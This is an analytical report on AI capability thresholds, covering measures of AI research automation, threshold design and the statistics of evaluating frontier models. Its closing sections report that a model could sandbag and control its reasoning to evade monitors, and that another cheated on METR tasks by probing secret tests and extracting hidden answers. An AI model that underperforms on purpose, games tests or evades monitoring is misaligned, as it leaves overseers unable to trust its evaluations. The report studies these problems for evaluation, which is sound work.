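The practical problems come from how people use, copy and modify AI models. Officials can inspect a laser when it crosses a border, but a model hosted in one country can answer users in a hundred others at once, and anyone who obtains its weights can copy them without depriving the owner of them. A laser's power also stays much the same after sale, whereas further training can give a model new abilities after officials have assessed it. De Mooy therefore wants any published threshold to serve only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous capabilities and a new review after major changes to the model.

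## Describing how far a system can do AI research

AI research here means making AI models more capable, which includes choosing ideas, writing training code, running experiments and deciding what goes into the next model. A model that does this work well poses a different danger from one that breaks into networks, because harm does not require an attacker and the developer can use the model for months before any customer has it. The main worry is that it could speed up progress so much that later models gain other kinds of dangerous abilities before testers, regulators or the company's own staff can respond.

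### Four stages

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for quite different situations. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that some definitions would cover almost any technology, because they require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement. Anthropic's much narrower definition, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, requires a model to build its successor fully autonomously.

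A classification has to separate at least four stages. In these examples Plover, the imaginary model that scored highest on AI research in an earlier section, works for a developer that wants to make training cheaper:

- In assistance, Plover explains an error message or drafts part of a program, and a researcher does the rest.
- In directed research, a researcher chooses an idea. Plover writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result, and the researcher decides what to do with it.
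- In unsupervised research, Plover chooses the idea, tests it, judges the result and builds the improvement into the next model.
- In self-sustaining acceleration, each new model finds improvements faster than its predecessor did, although the developer adds no staff or computing power.

A system that can do AI research without people will not necessarily keep speeding it up. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because improvements may become harder to find or may have to wait for more chips. Suppose Plover, working alone, takes 30 days to find an improvement that makes its successor 10% faster at research. If the next improvement is 20% harder to find, the successor needs about 33 days, so progress slows even though no person takes part.

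Acceleration could also begin while people still do some of the work. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, objects in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report overlooks a substantial acceleration before full automation. A scheme triggered only by full automation could therefore act too late.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish automatability from automation. Research is automatable once AI can match human researchers' improvements without help and at the same cost. Automation is a company's actual use of that capability. A company may still employ people for automatable research because of regulation or slow adoption, so a count of the work AI does today can understate what AI can do.

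### Acceleration as a threshold

OpenAI has High and Critical levels for AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has levels for machine-learning research. Anthropic tests for a sustained twofold acceleration and has not found one so far. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development as well as at release. This matters for AI research because a company can rely heavily on a model it never releases.

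A threshold based on acceleration comes close to what people fear, but it is hard to apply. The company has to choose a measure of progress and a normal pace to compare it with, then work out what caused any change. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that staff numbers at frontier companies grow by a factor of two to three each year, and the world's AI computing capacity by a factor of about 3.3. Either kind of growth could speed up progress without any contribution from AI.

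The word "sustained" also creates a delay. A company that waits six months to confirm that its pace has doubled will already have made what used to be a year's worth of progress. Developers therefore need earlier signs, and Anthropic and OpenAI each published some in September 2026.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company. The name refers to O\*NET, a database that breaks American jobs down into tasks. Epoch AI considered its entry for computer researchers too vague to track automation, and its own list gets down to tasks such as watching a training run for problems. It rates each task from 0 to 5:

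| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Not used | Nothing | Everything |
| 1: Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | The same work in the same way |
| 2: Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review everything |
| 3: Collaborates | Large parts, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the parts together |
| 4: Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
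| 5: Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 correspond to assistance, and levels 3 and 4 to directed research. A company would reach unsupervised research when every necessary task was at level 5. The scale has no level for self-sustaining acceleration, because it rates tasks one at a time and does not measure the speed of the whole process.

On 17 September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, so at least 64% was at level 3. No measured area had reached level 5. Anthropic produced these figures itself from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

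A model that "leads" at level 4 receives its task from someone else, who can correct its work and must approve the result. The word is easy to misread because a person who leads a research team usually decides what the team studies. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, makes a stronger claim than the scale does.

The ratings are uncertain. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and invites others to develop better methods. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reported that Anthropic acknowledged that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. If a model rates the contributions of its own model family too generously, the index would rise even if the models did no more research. If Anthropic uses the same method each time, the rise since February is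 better evidence than the exact level. Ghaffary reported that the company also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, which would let them check a sample of the ratings.

Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises this work. About 30,000 agents were active at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reached a person. Researchers also supervise the agents they use, but judging by these figures, much of the safety monitoring already depends on other software.

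### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached the goal it set the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it says would also work under human supervision.

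OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements and named no success rate that a system must reach to count as an intern. Its evidence includes several kinds of data:

- By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than that of the human staff.
- The median researcher, ranked by use of agents, used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At the 90th percentile the figure was more than $7,000.
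- Success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose from January to July, at several levels of difficulty.
- More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

The 3.1 figure measures running time, so an agent that spends eight hours on a useless experiment adds one workday, just as a productive agent does. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the figure as the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

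The success rates are more useful to a classifier, but they have limitations. OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether each task had succeeded, and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. If failed research is more likely than successful research to end without a clear result, the published rates are too high. Researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, presumably favoring those they expected an agent to do well. The figure on interventions covers tasks that fit within a working day, while the definition of an intern includes tasks that take several days.

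OpenAI's records show that agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of that output. OpenAI says people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

OpenAI says it does not know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. On the same weekend, its chief scientist published an essay calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

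### Why the measures disagree

Anthropic reports that Claude leads a quarter of its research, and its engineers reported in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Yet the company has not found a sustained twofold acceleration. These statements can all be true, because speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

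speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of research time that AI automates, and s is how many times faster AI does that work. If a project takes 100 hours and AI does 30 of them ten times faster, those 30 hours shrink to 3, the other 70 remain, and the project takes 73 hours. With f = 0.3 and s = 10, the speed-up is 100/73, or about 1.37.

If the automated part took no time at all, the speed-up would be 1/(1 − f). A twofold speed-up therefore needs f to be at least 0.5, however fast the AI is. With s = 10, it needs f to be about 0.56.

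The calculation of s has to include the time people spend checking the results. If an agent finishes ten hours of work in one hour but a colleague needs four hours to review it, s is 2 instead of 10, and automating 30% of the project gives a speed-up of only 1.18. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code.

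The 26% in Anthropic's index is not quite f, because it is a share of work, not of time. If the two shares were equal and Claude did that work instantly, the speed-up from that work alone would be 1.35. Most of any further gain would have to come from the 64% or so of the work on which Claude collaborates. The table assumes that Claude does the 26% ten times faster and has no effect on the remaining 10%.

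| Speed-up where Claude collaborates | Speed-up of all research |
|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 2.2 times |

The same index can therefore go with a result above or below a twofold threshold, depending on the gain at level 3, which the index doesn't measure.

Figures for programming alone can mislead in the same way. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If programming takes 40% of a research project, an eightfold speed-up in programming would make the whole project 1.54 times faster, compared with 1.43 times for a fourfold speed-up. The difference is small because most of the remaining time goes on other work.

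The formula is also limited because it assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks, one after another. If programming takes much less time, a team may run ten experiments at once where it used to run one, and its results could improve by more than the formula predicts. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly.

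Better data would narrow the range. Chan and colleagues' *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, how they split research spending between computing and staff, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research. Records of researchers' time would give a much better estimate of f than the amount of code or the number of running agents.

### Tests of research without people

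AI systems have become very good at research tasks with a clear answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, in which a model must rerun the analysis behind a published paper and confirm the results. Success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Agents have also beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models. Both tasks give the agent a clear goal and a score it can keep trying to improve.

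In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent can do research in which it has to decide what would answer the question. They gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work as if reviewing it for the conference.

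The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one an overall score of 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agent's ideas were much like those of the original researchers, but it tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as important findings.

The agent failed mostly because of poor judgment. Both runs ended with more than half the model budget unspent and hours remaining. The agent's own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds, and they found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agent usually responded by adding caveats to its existing findings. It gave up its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards.

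Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, Codex, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that a bad harness caused the result.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work. They may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. The comparison was demanding because the agent had six days to answer questions that the original researchers had spent months on. GPT-6 Astra came out after the study, so the result is evidence about the models of mid-2026.

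Other researchers have avoided reviewer bias by submitting AI-written papers to conferences without telling the reviewers who wrote them. In 2025, one of three papers from the AI Scientist-v2 system passed the acceptance threshold for a workshop. Kirgis and colleagues consider this weak evidence. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many AI papers and report only the successes.

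Some evidence suggests that AI judgment is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of human researchers' decisions with Claude's, in which Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. However, Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it tested choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than planning a project from the start.

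On this evidence, the models of mid-2026 could do directed but not unsupervised research. Anthropic describes its position similarly. According to The Decoder, the company sees itself on a path where AI keeps making research more efficient and people keep control of the direction of that research.

### Whether each generation speeds up the next

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, worked out how strong the feedback between models and research would have to be to sustain an acceleration. A better model makes research more productive. Research then finds more efficient training methods, and these produce a better model. Whether the process speeds up or fades depends on the product of three quantities:

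return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from efficiency > 1

Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in a result divided by the percentage change in its cause. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is high when a developer needs little computing power to train a model of a given capability. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

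They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimate the last quantity at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The research gain per point must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%. If a developer's new model scored one point higher than its old one, the developer would cross the threshold if the new model made its research more than about 15% more productive.

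They then estimated the actual productivity gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the gain was about 9% a point, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

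The fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's review of the February Risk Report also criticised the use of a staff survey, because earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. If productivity had only doubled, the gain would be about 4% a point, far below the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain as the gain. The value of 1 for the return to research relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but another estimate in the same paper, which includes all stages of training, is a tenfold increase. With that figure and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, which the 9% estimate would exceed. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. The calculation does not include the growth OpenAI reported in July, a 100-fold increase over six months in the share of its research computing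 devoted to internal coding agents.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun but could begin soon.

If AI starts to speed up its own development, several limits could stop the acceleration. Experiments need computing power, so an agent with many good ideas may have to wait for chips to test them. Some improvements also have a natural limit. Software that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Such limits would produce a growth spurt, in which AI quickly makes the improvements it is good at and then progress slows.

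Acceleration might also be narrow. AI could improve rapidly at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but slowly at work that is harder to judge. Narrow progress might have little effect on the economy but still matter for risk, because a computer can also check whether an exploit works.

Forecasts, like measurements, need care because they can predict different things. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance, and skilled forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (computing power combined with algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system could autonomously build its successor by the end of 2028. These forecasts could both be reasonable, since the survey is about acceleration and Clark's forecast is about unsupervised research.

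Outsiders can't determine from public data how far a system can do AI research, because almost all information about research automation comes from what companies choose to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, warns that it may be hard to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

### Proposals for drawing the line

Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, want governments to specify when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which they wrote with colleagues, proposes that once research crosses this threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. This would not stop all AI development.

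They are not certain that slowing research would do more good than harm, and they worry that badly designed rules could concentrate power in a few companies. They therefore recommend preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never arose, starting with better information. Companies would voluntarily publish data on how much research AI does, and Congress would require them to disclose how they manage the risks.

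Two bills they discuss would require companies to report on models they use only internally:

- The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require reports about an internal model that "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" AI research.
- The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require a public account of how a developer decides to use a model internally, regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

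The June bill's wording leaves important cases unclear. A model at level 4 of Epoch AI's scale does most of a task after a person asks for it, so its developer could argue that it never acted "unprompted", even if it doubled the pace of research. "Materially" could mean a gain of 10% or of 100%. The FRONTIER Act's reports on internal use avoid both problems because they don't depend on how much research a model can do by itself.

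The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit organisation, has started a project on recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson distinguishes such self-improvement from routine AI development and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The question concerns how a company sets up a model as well as the model itself. For example, Plover poses little danger of this kind when it only answers a researcher's questions. If the company lets it start training runs, change the training code and approve its own results, the same model needs much stricter supervision.

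A threshold based on configurations would be easier to check in advance than one based on acceleration, because an auditor can look up a model's permissions. It would be less useful if people gradually lost the time to examine the work but still formally approved every step.

Any threshold that restricts research also has to account for how companies use the computing power it frees. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. The restriction served its purpose of moving work away from the model that caused concern, but a rule intended to slow AI research as a whole would have to cover the other models too.

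## Setting levels and deciding which one a model has reached

OpenAI was able to restrict work on Astra in August 2026 because it had already defined a Critical cyber capability and what it had to do if a model reached one. Designing a level means starting from a particular harm and deciding in advance which capabilities qualify and what must follow. Placing a model means deciding whether it has reached the level, usually from a few imperfect tests, and developers often have to act before they are sure.

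### From a threat model to an action

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the imaginary model that scored highest on cyber operations in an earlier section, wants a level for attacks on hospitals. It can design one in six steps:

1. It states a threat model. A gang without expert programmers uses Kestrel to break into hospital networks and lock the patient records.
2. It works out which capability the gang needs. Starting from one stolen password, the model must be able to take control of the whole network without expert help.
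3. It chooses an indicator. Testers build a cyber range that copies a typical hospital network and record how often Kestrel takes control.
4. It sets a cut-off at a 10% success rate. A gang that attacked 20 hospitals at that rate would have an 88% chance of getting into at least one.
5. It adds a safety margin. A better harness might double the rate after the test, so the developer will act at 5%.
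6. It names the action. Above 5%, only customers whose identity it has checked may use Kestrel for security work, and staff must encrypt every stored copy of the weights.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests building the threat model by working back from the worst plausible outcomes, using past attacks such as the NotPetya malware as a guide. It also advises developers to write down what they assume about the attacker's tools, skills and resources. Every later step depends on these assumptions. For example, if the gang has no stolen password, Kestrel must also get in from outside, and a cyber range that starts inside the network would not test whether it can.

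Besides capability thresholds, the Forum describes risk thresholds, which set a maximum likelihood or severity of harm, and outcome thresholds, which are based on how much the model helps to bring about a given scenario. Risk thresholds are the most directly tied to what people care about, but nobody can yet estimate such risks reliably. For cyber operations, most companies therefore compromise by using capability thresholds, which are less direct but easier to measure.

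Some proposals begin with the indicator instead of the threat model. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want shared safety standards to include capability limits based mainly on perplexity, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

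Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, but it doesn't measure any particular harm. Kestrel could have the same perplexity as a model that is useless at hacking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from the company's internal code. OpenAI would use other evaluations alongside perplexity, which is better suited to deciding when to run specific tests than to setting a level.

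The less often a developer tests, the larger the safety margin it needs. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier releases at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023. Suppose a scheme sets a threshold at a time horizon of 10 hours, and horizons double every 4.7 months, the rate AISI estimated for cyber tasks in February. The horizon grows by about 27% in 49 days, so a developer that tests at that interval should act at 7.9 hours. With 170 days between tests, it should act at 4.4 hours. Indicators that lag behind events, such as a sustained doubling of research speed, need an even larger margin.

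### False alarms and misses

Tests rarely prove which side of a line a model is on, so the developer has to act on a probability, p, that the model is over it. A false alarm means guarding a model that didn't need it, at a cost of C_fp. A miss means leaving a dangerous model unguarded, at a cost of C_fn. Guarding the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and not guarding it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. The developer should therefore treat the model as over the line when:

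p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If a false alarm about Kestrel costs $10 million in lost sales and delayed work, and a miss costs $200 million, the developer should guard Kestrel when the probability that it is over the line exceeds 10/210, or about 4.8%. At a probability of 10%, leaving Kestrel unguarded costs $20 million on average and guarding it costs $9 million, so guarding it is the better choice even though it is probably under the line.

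| Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Probability that justifies acting |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 20% |
| 20 times | 4.8% |
| 100 times | 1.0% |

The formula assumes that safeguards would prevent the whole loss. If they would prevent only half of it, the avoidable cost of a miss is $100 million and the cut-off rises to 9.1%.

False alarms waste computing power and hinder defenders. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders meet high refusal rates when they ask frontier models for help with legitimate security work. If a hospital's security team can't get help finding a flaw, it may leave the flaw open to a criminal, so false alarms can lead to successful attacks.

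A developer can need several probability cut-offs for one model, because each action has its own costs. If isolating Kestrel during tests costs $2 million and could prevent an escape that would cost $200 million, a 1% chance of that escape is enough to justify isolating it. Delaying a release costs more, so it needs stronger evidence. OpenAI did something similar with Astra, restricting internal work more than three weeks before it decided which level the model had reached.

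A reassuring test result lowers p, but often by less than people expect. Suppose evaluators begin with a 30% probability that Kestrel is over the line. Their test flags 90% of the models that are over the line and 10% of those that are under it, and it doesn't flag Kestrel. Out of 1,000 models like this, 300 would be over the line, and the test would miss 30 of them. It would pass 630 of the other 700. The probability that Kestrel is over the line is therefore 30/660, or 4.5%, which is just below the cut-off. If the evaluators had started at 50%, the same result would have left them at 10%, and they would still have to treat Kestrel as over the line.

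### Precautionary designations

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, developers can rule out a level only when the probability that the model has reached it is below about 5%. Many tests are too weak to show this, which is why developers assign levels to models that they "cannot rule out" as dangerous.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model, to be "very capable" in cybersecurity but below High. For its successor, GPT-5.3-Codex, the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of a High capability but would apply the safeguards anyway because it could not rule that level out. OpenAI used the same phrase in August, when it announced its suspicion about Astra. Its wording fits the rule above, but outsiders can't check whether OpenAI follows that rule because it hasn't published a cost ratio or a probability for these decisions.

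OpenAI also reversed the starting assumption, saying in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* that it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. Under that policy, a developer needs evidence to classify a model below High, and without that evidence the model gets more protection.

Assigning a level as a precaution makes the level less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity: Sol, the flagship; Terra, a cheaper model; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. A reader can't tell from "treating as High" whether the evidence for Luna is as strong as the evidence for Sol. If tests can never rule out a level, every new model will eventually be assigned to it.

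Developers could avoid much of this confusion by publishing the basis for a level next to the level. GPT-5.3-Codex would then be labelled "High, not ruled out". Astra would have moved from "Critical, not ruled out" on 7 August to "Critical, shown" on 1 September. Both labels could require the same safeguards, but readers would know that better evidence might still overturn a "not ruled out" level.

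### What a handful of runs can establish

Evaluators often run a test only about ten times, because each run can take many hours. Suppose Kestrel fails all ten of its runs on the hospital range. If its true success rate is s, the chance of ten failures is (1 − s)^10. That chance falls to 5% when s is about 26%, so at the usual 95% standard the result is compatible with any success rate up to 26%, and Kestrel could be far over the 10% line. A gang using a model that succeeds 26% of the time would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attacks.

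Testers need 29 runs without a success to exclude a success rate of 10% or more. They need 59 to exclude 5%, the rate at which the developer has promised to act, and 299 to exclude 1%. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on AISI's hardest range, 59 runs would cost about $9,900, which is very little compared with the harm of wrongly concluding that a model is below the limit.

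Small samples also make it hard to rank models. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10. The exact 95% confidence intervals are about 7% to 65% and 26% to 88%, so the true rates could be the same. If the checkpoints were equally good and chance alone had divided the nine successes between them, a gap of three or more would appear about 37% of the time. The later checkpoint may well be better, but these attempts don't establish it. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

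A run of successes is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts on the Zero Energy range, which puts its true success rate on that range above 78%, at the same 95% standard. This lower bound applies only to that one simulated network. Repeating the test reduces the uncertainty due to chance but doesn't make the simulation any more like a real company.

The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to judge whether a model has reached a level by combining evidence from several kinds of test. It lists five abilities that would together suggest a model has crossed a cyber threshold: planning attacks, finding a new zero-day exploit, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a network and attacking a hardened target without human help. The Forum says nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough. Adding tests helps less if they all share a weakness, such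 as a poor harness, because they will all fail to detect the same capability.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means trying to bring out the most a model can do. When it is weak, the score is too low and the model may be assigned the wrong level. The usual sign of weak elicitation is a score that changes a lot when testers change something other than the model. For example, Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a different harness.

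Refusals can produce an especially misleading low score. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often a model responds to advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or building a chain of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a further-trained version of Sol, completed 95.0%. The gap mostly reflects how often each model refuses, since OpenAI rates both models High and Sol did better than the specialised model on some tests of skill.

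Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on RemoteExploitBench, while GPT-6 Astra refused all of them. An evaluator who recorded Astra's result as 0% and read it as a measure of capability would have placed Astra, a Critical model, near the bottom of the scale. Testers should count refusals separately from failures and ask the developer for a version with fewer safeguards.

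A tight budget can hide capability too. On ExploitBench, where a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack, OpenAI normally stops an agent after 300 turns. Sol did best under that limit, but its lead over GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. If a score is still rising when the budget runs out, the testers haven't found the model's limit and should report the score as a minimum.

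The Forum notes that developers often test a model before they add any safeguards, after they add them, and as close to release as possible. The last test is necessary because further training can give the model new skills.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A test is saturated when models score so high that it can no longer measure improvement. Cyber tests can reach this point within months. OpenAI's models scored 27% on the company's capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025 and 76% in November, so the challenges could not have measured another gain of that size.

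A perfect score on a hard enough test can show that a model has reached a level, but not that it is below the next one, because a much stronger model would get the same score. To find out whether the model has reached the next level, developers have to write a harder test or consult experts.

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization rather than skill. Testers can check for contamination by comparing the model's scores on old problems with its scores on new ones that need the same skill. A much lower score on the new problems suggests that the model memorized the old answers.

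Astra's placement involved both problems. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, and OpenAI was concerned about contamination. The company built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra again did much better than Sol. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack, which it could not have done from memory.

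OpenAI then had experts test Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For the browser, Astra built a complete attack that ran commands on the underlying computer when someone opened a web page file. For the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control.

This is strong evidence that Astra can develop serious zero-day exploits. It is weaker evidence for one clause of the Critical threshold, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, because OpenAI's announcement describes only a few targets. A developer that follows the error-cost rule doesn't need proof of every clause before it acts. But anyone checking OpenAI's claim that Astra meets the definition would need to see the complete list of systems.

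### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators read a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before answering, to find out whether it has recognised a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for notes in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result.

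Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the most serious problem for anyone classifying a model. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform without being caught, OpenAI's monitors did not detect the underperformance. Astra was also better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write down incriminating information. OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and it found no sign of hidden messages in Astra's notes. The findings show that Astra could sandbag undetected, but provide little evidence that it does so unprompted.

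A low score is less reassuring if dangerous models might underperform on purpose. In the earlier example, a test that caught 90% of the models over the line reduced the probability that Kestrel was over it to 4.5%. If some do underperform on purpose and the test catches only 60% of dangerous models, the same result leaves a probability of 16%, more than three times the cut-off.

Testers can look for sandbagging without relying on the notes by comparing a model's results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks that need the same skills. They can also give it the same problem twice, once as an obvious test and once as ordinary work. If the model does worse on the dangerous tasks or the obvious test for no clear reason, it may be sandbagging.

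METR (2026) raised a related concern in June, before Astra's release. It found that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved quite openly, and took some comfort from OpenAI's ability to detect and report this. METR warned that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. Astra partly fits that description, because it scores better than Sol on alignment tests and its chain of thought has become less revealing. A week after release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable. Astra may be better behaved, but alignment tests that rely on its chain of thought can't establish whether it is.

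### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol time horizons

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's cheating can distort a measurement. METR tried to measure Sol's 50% time horizon on its software tasks. It defines cheating as trying to score better by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task rules out. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

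The measured time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

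Each treatment has a fault. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task properly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as a success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The top of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

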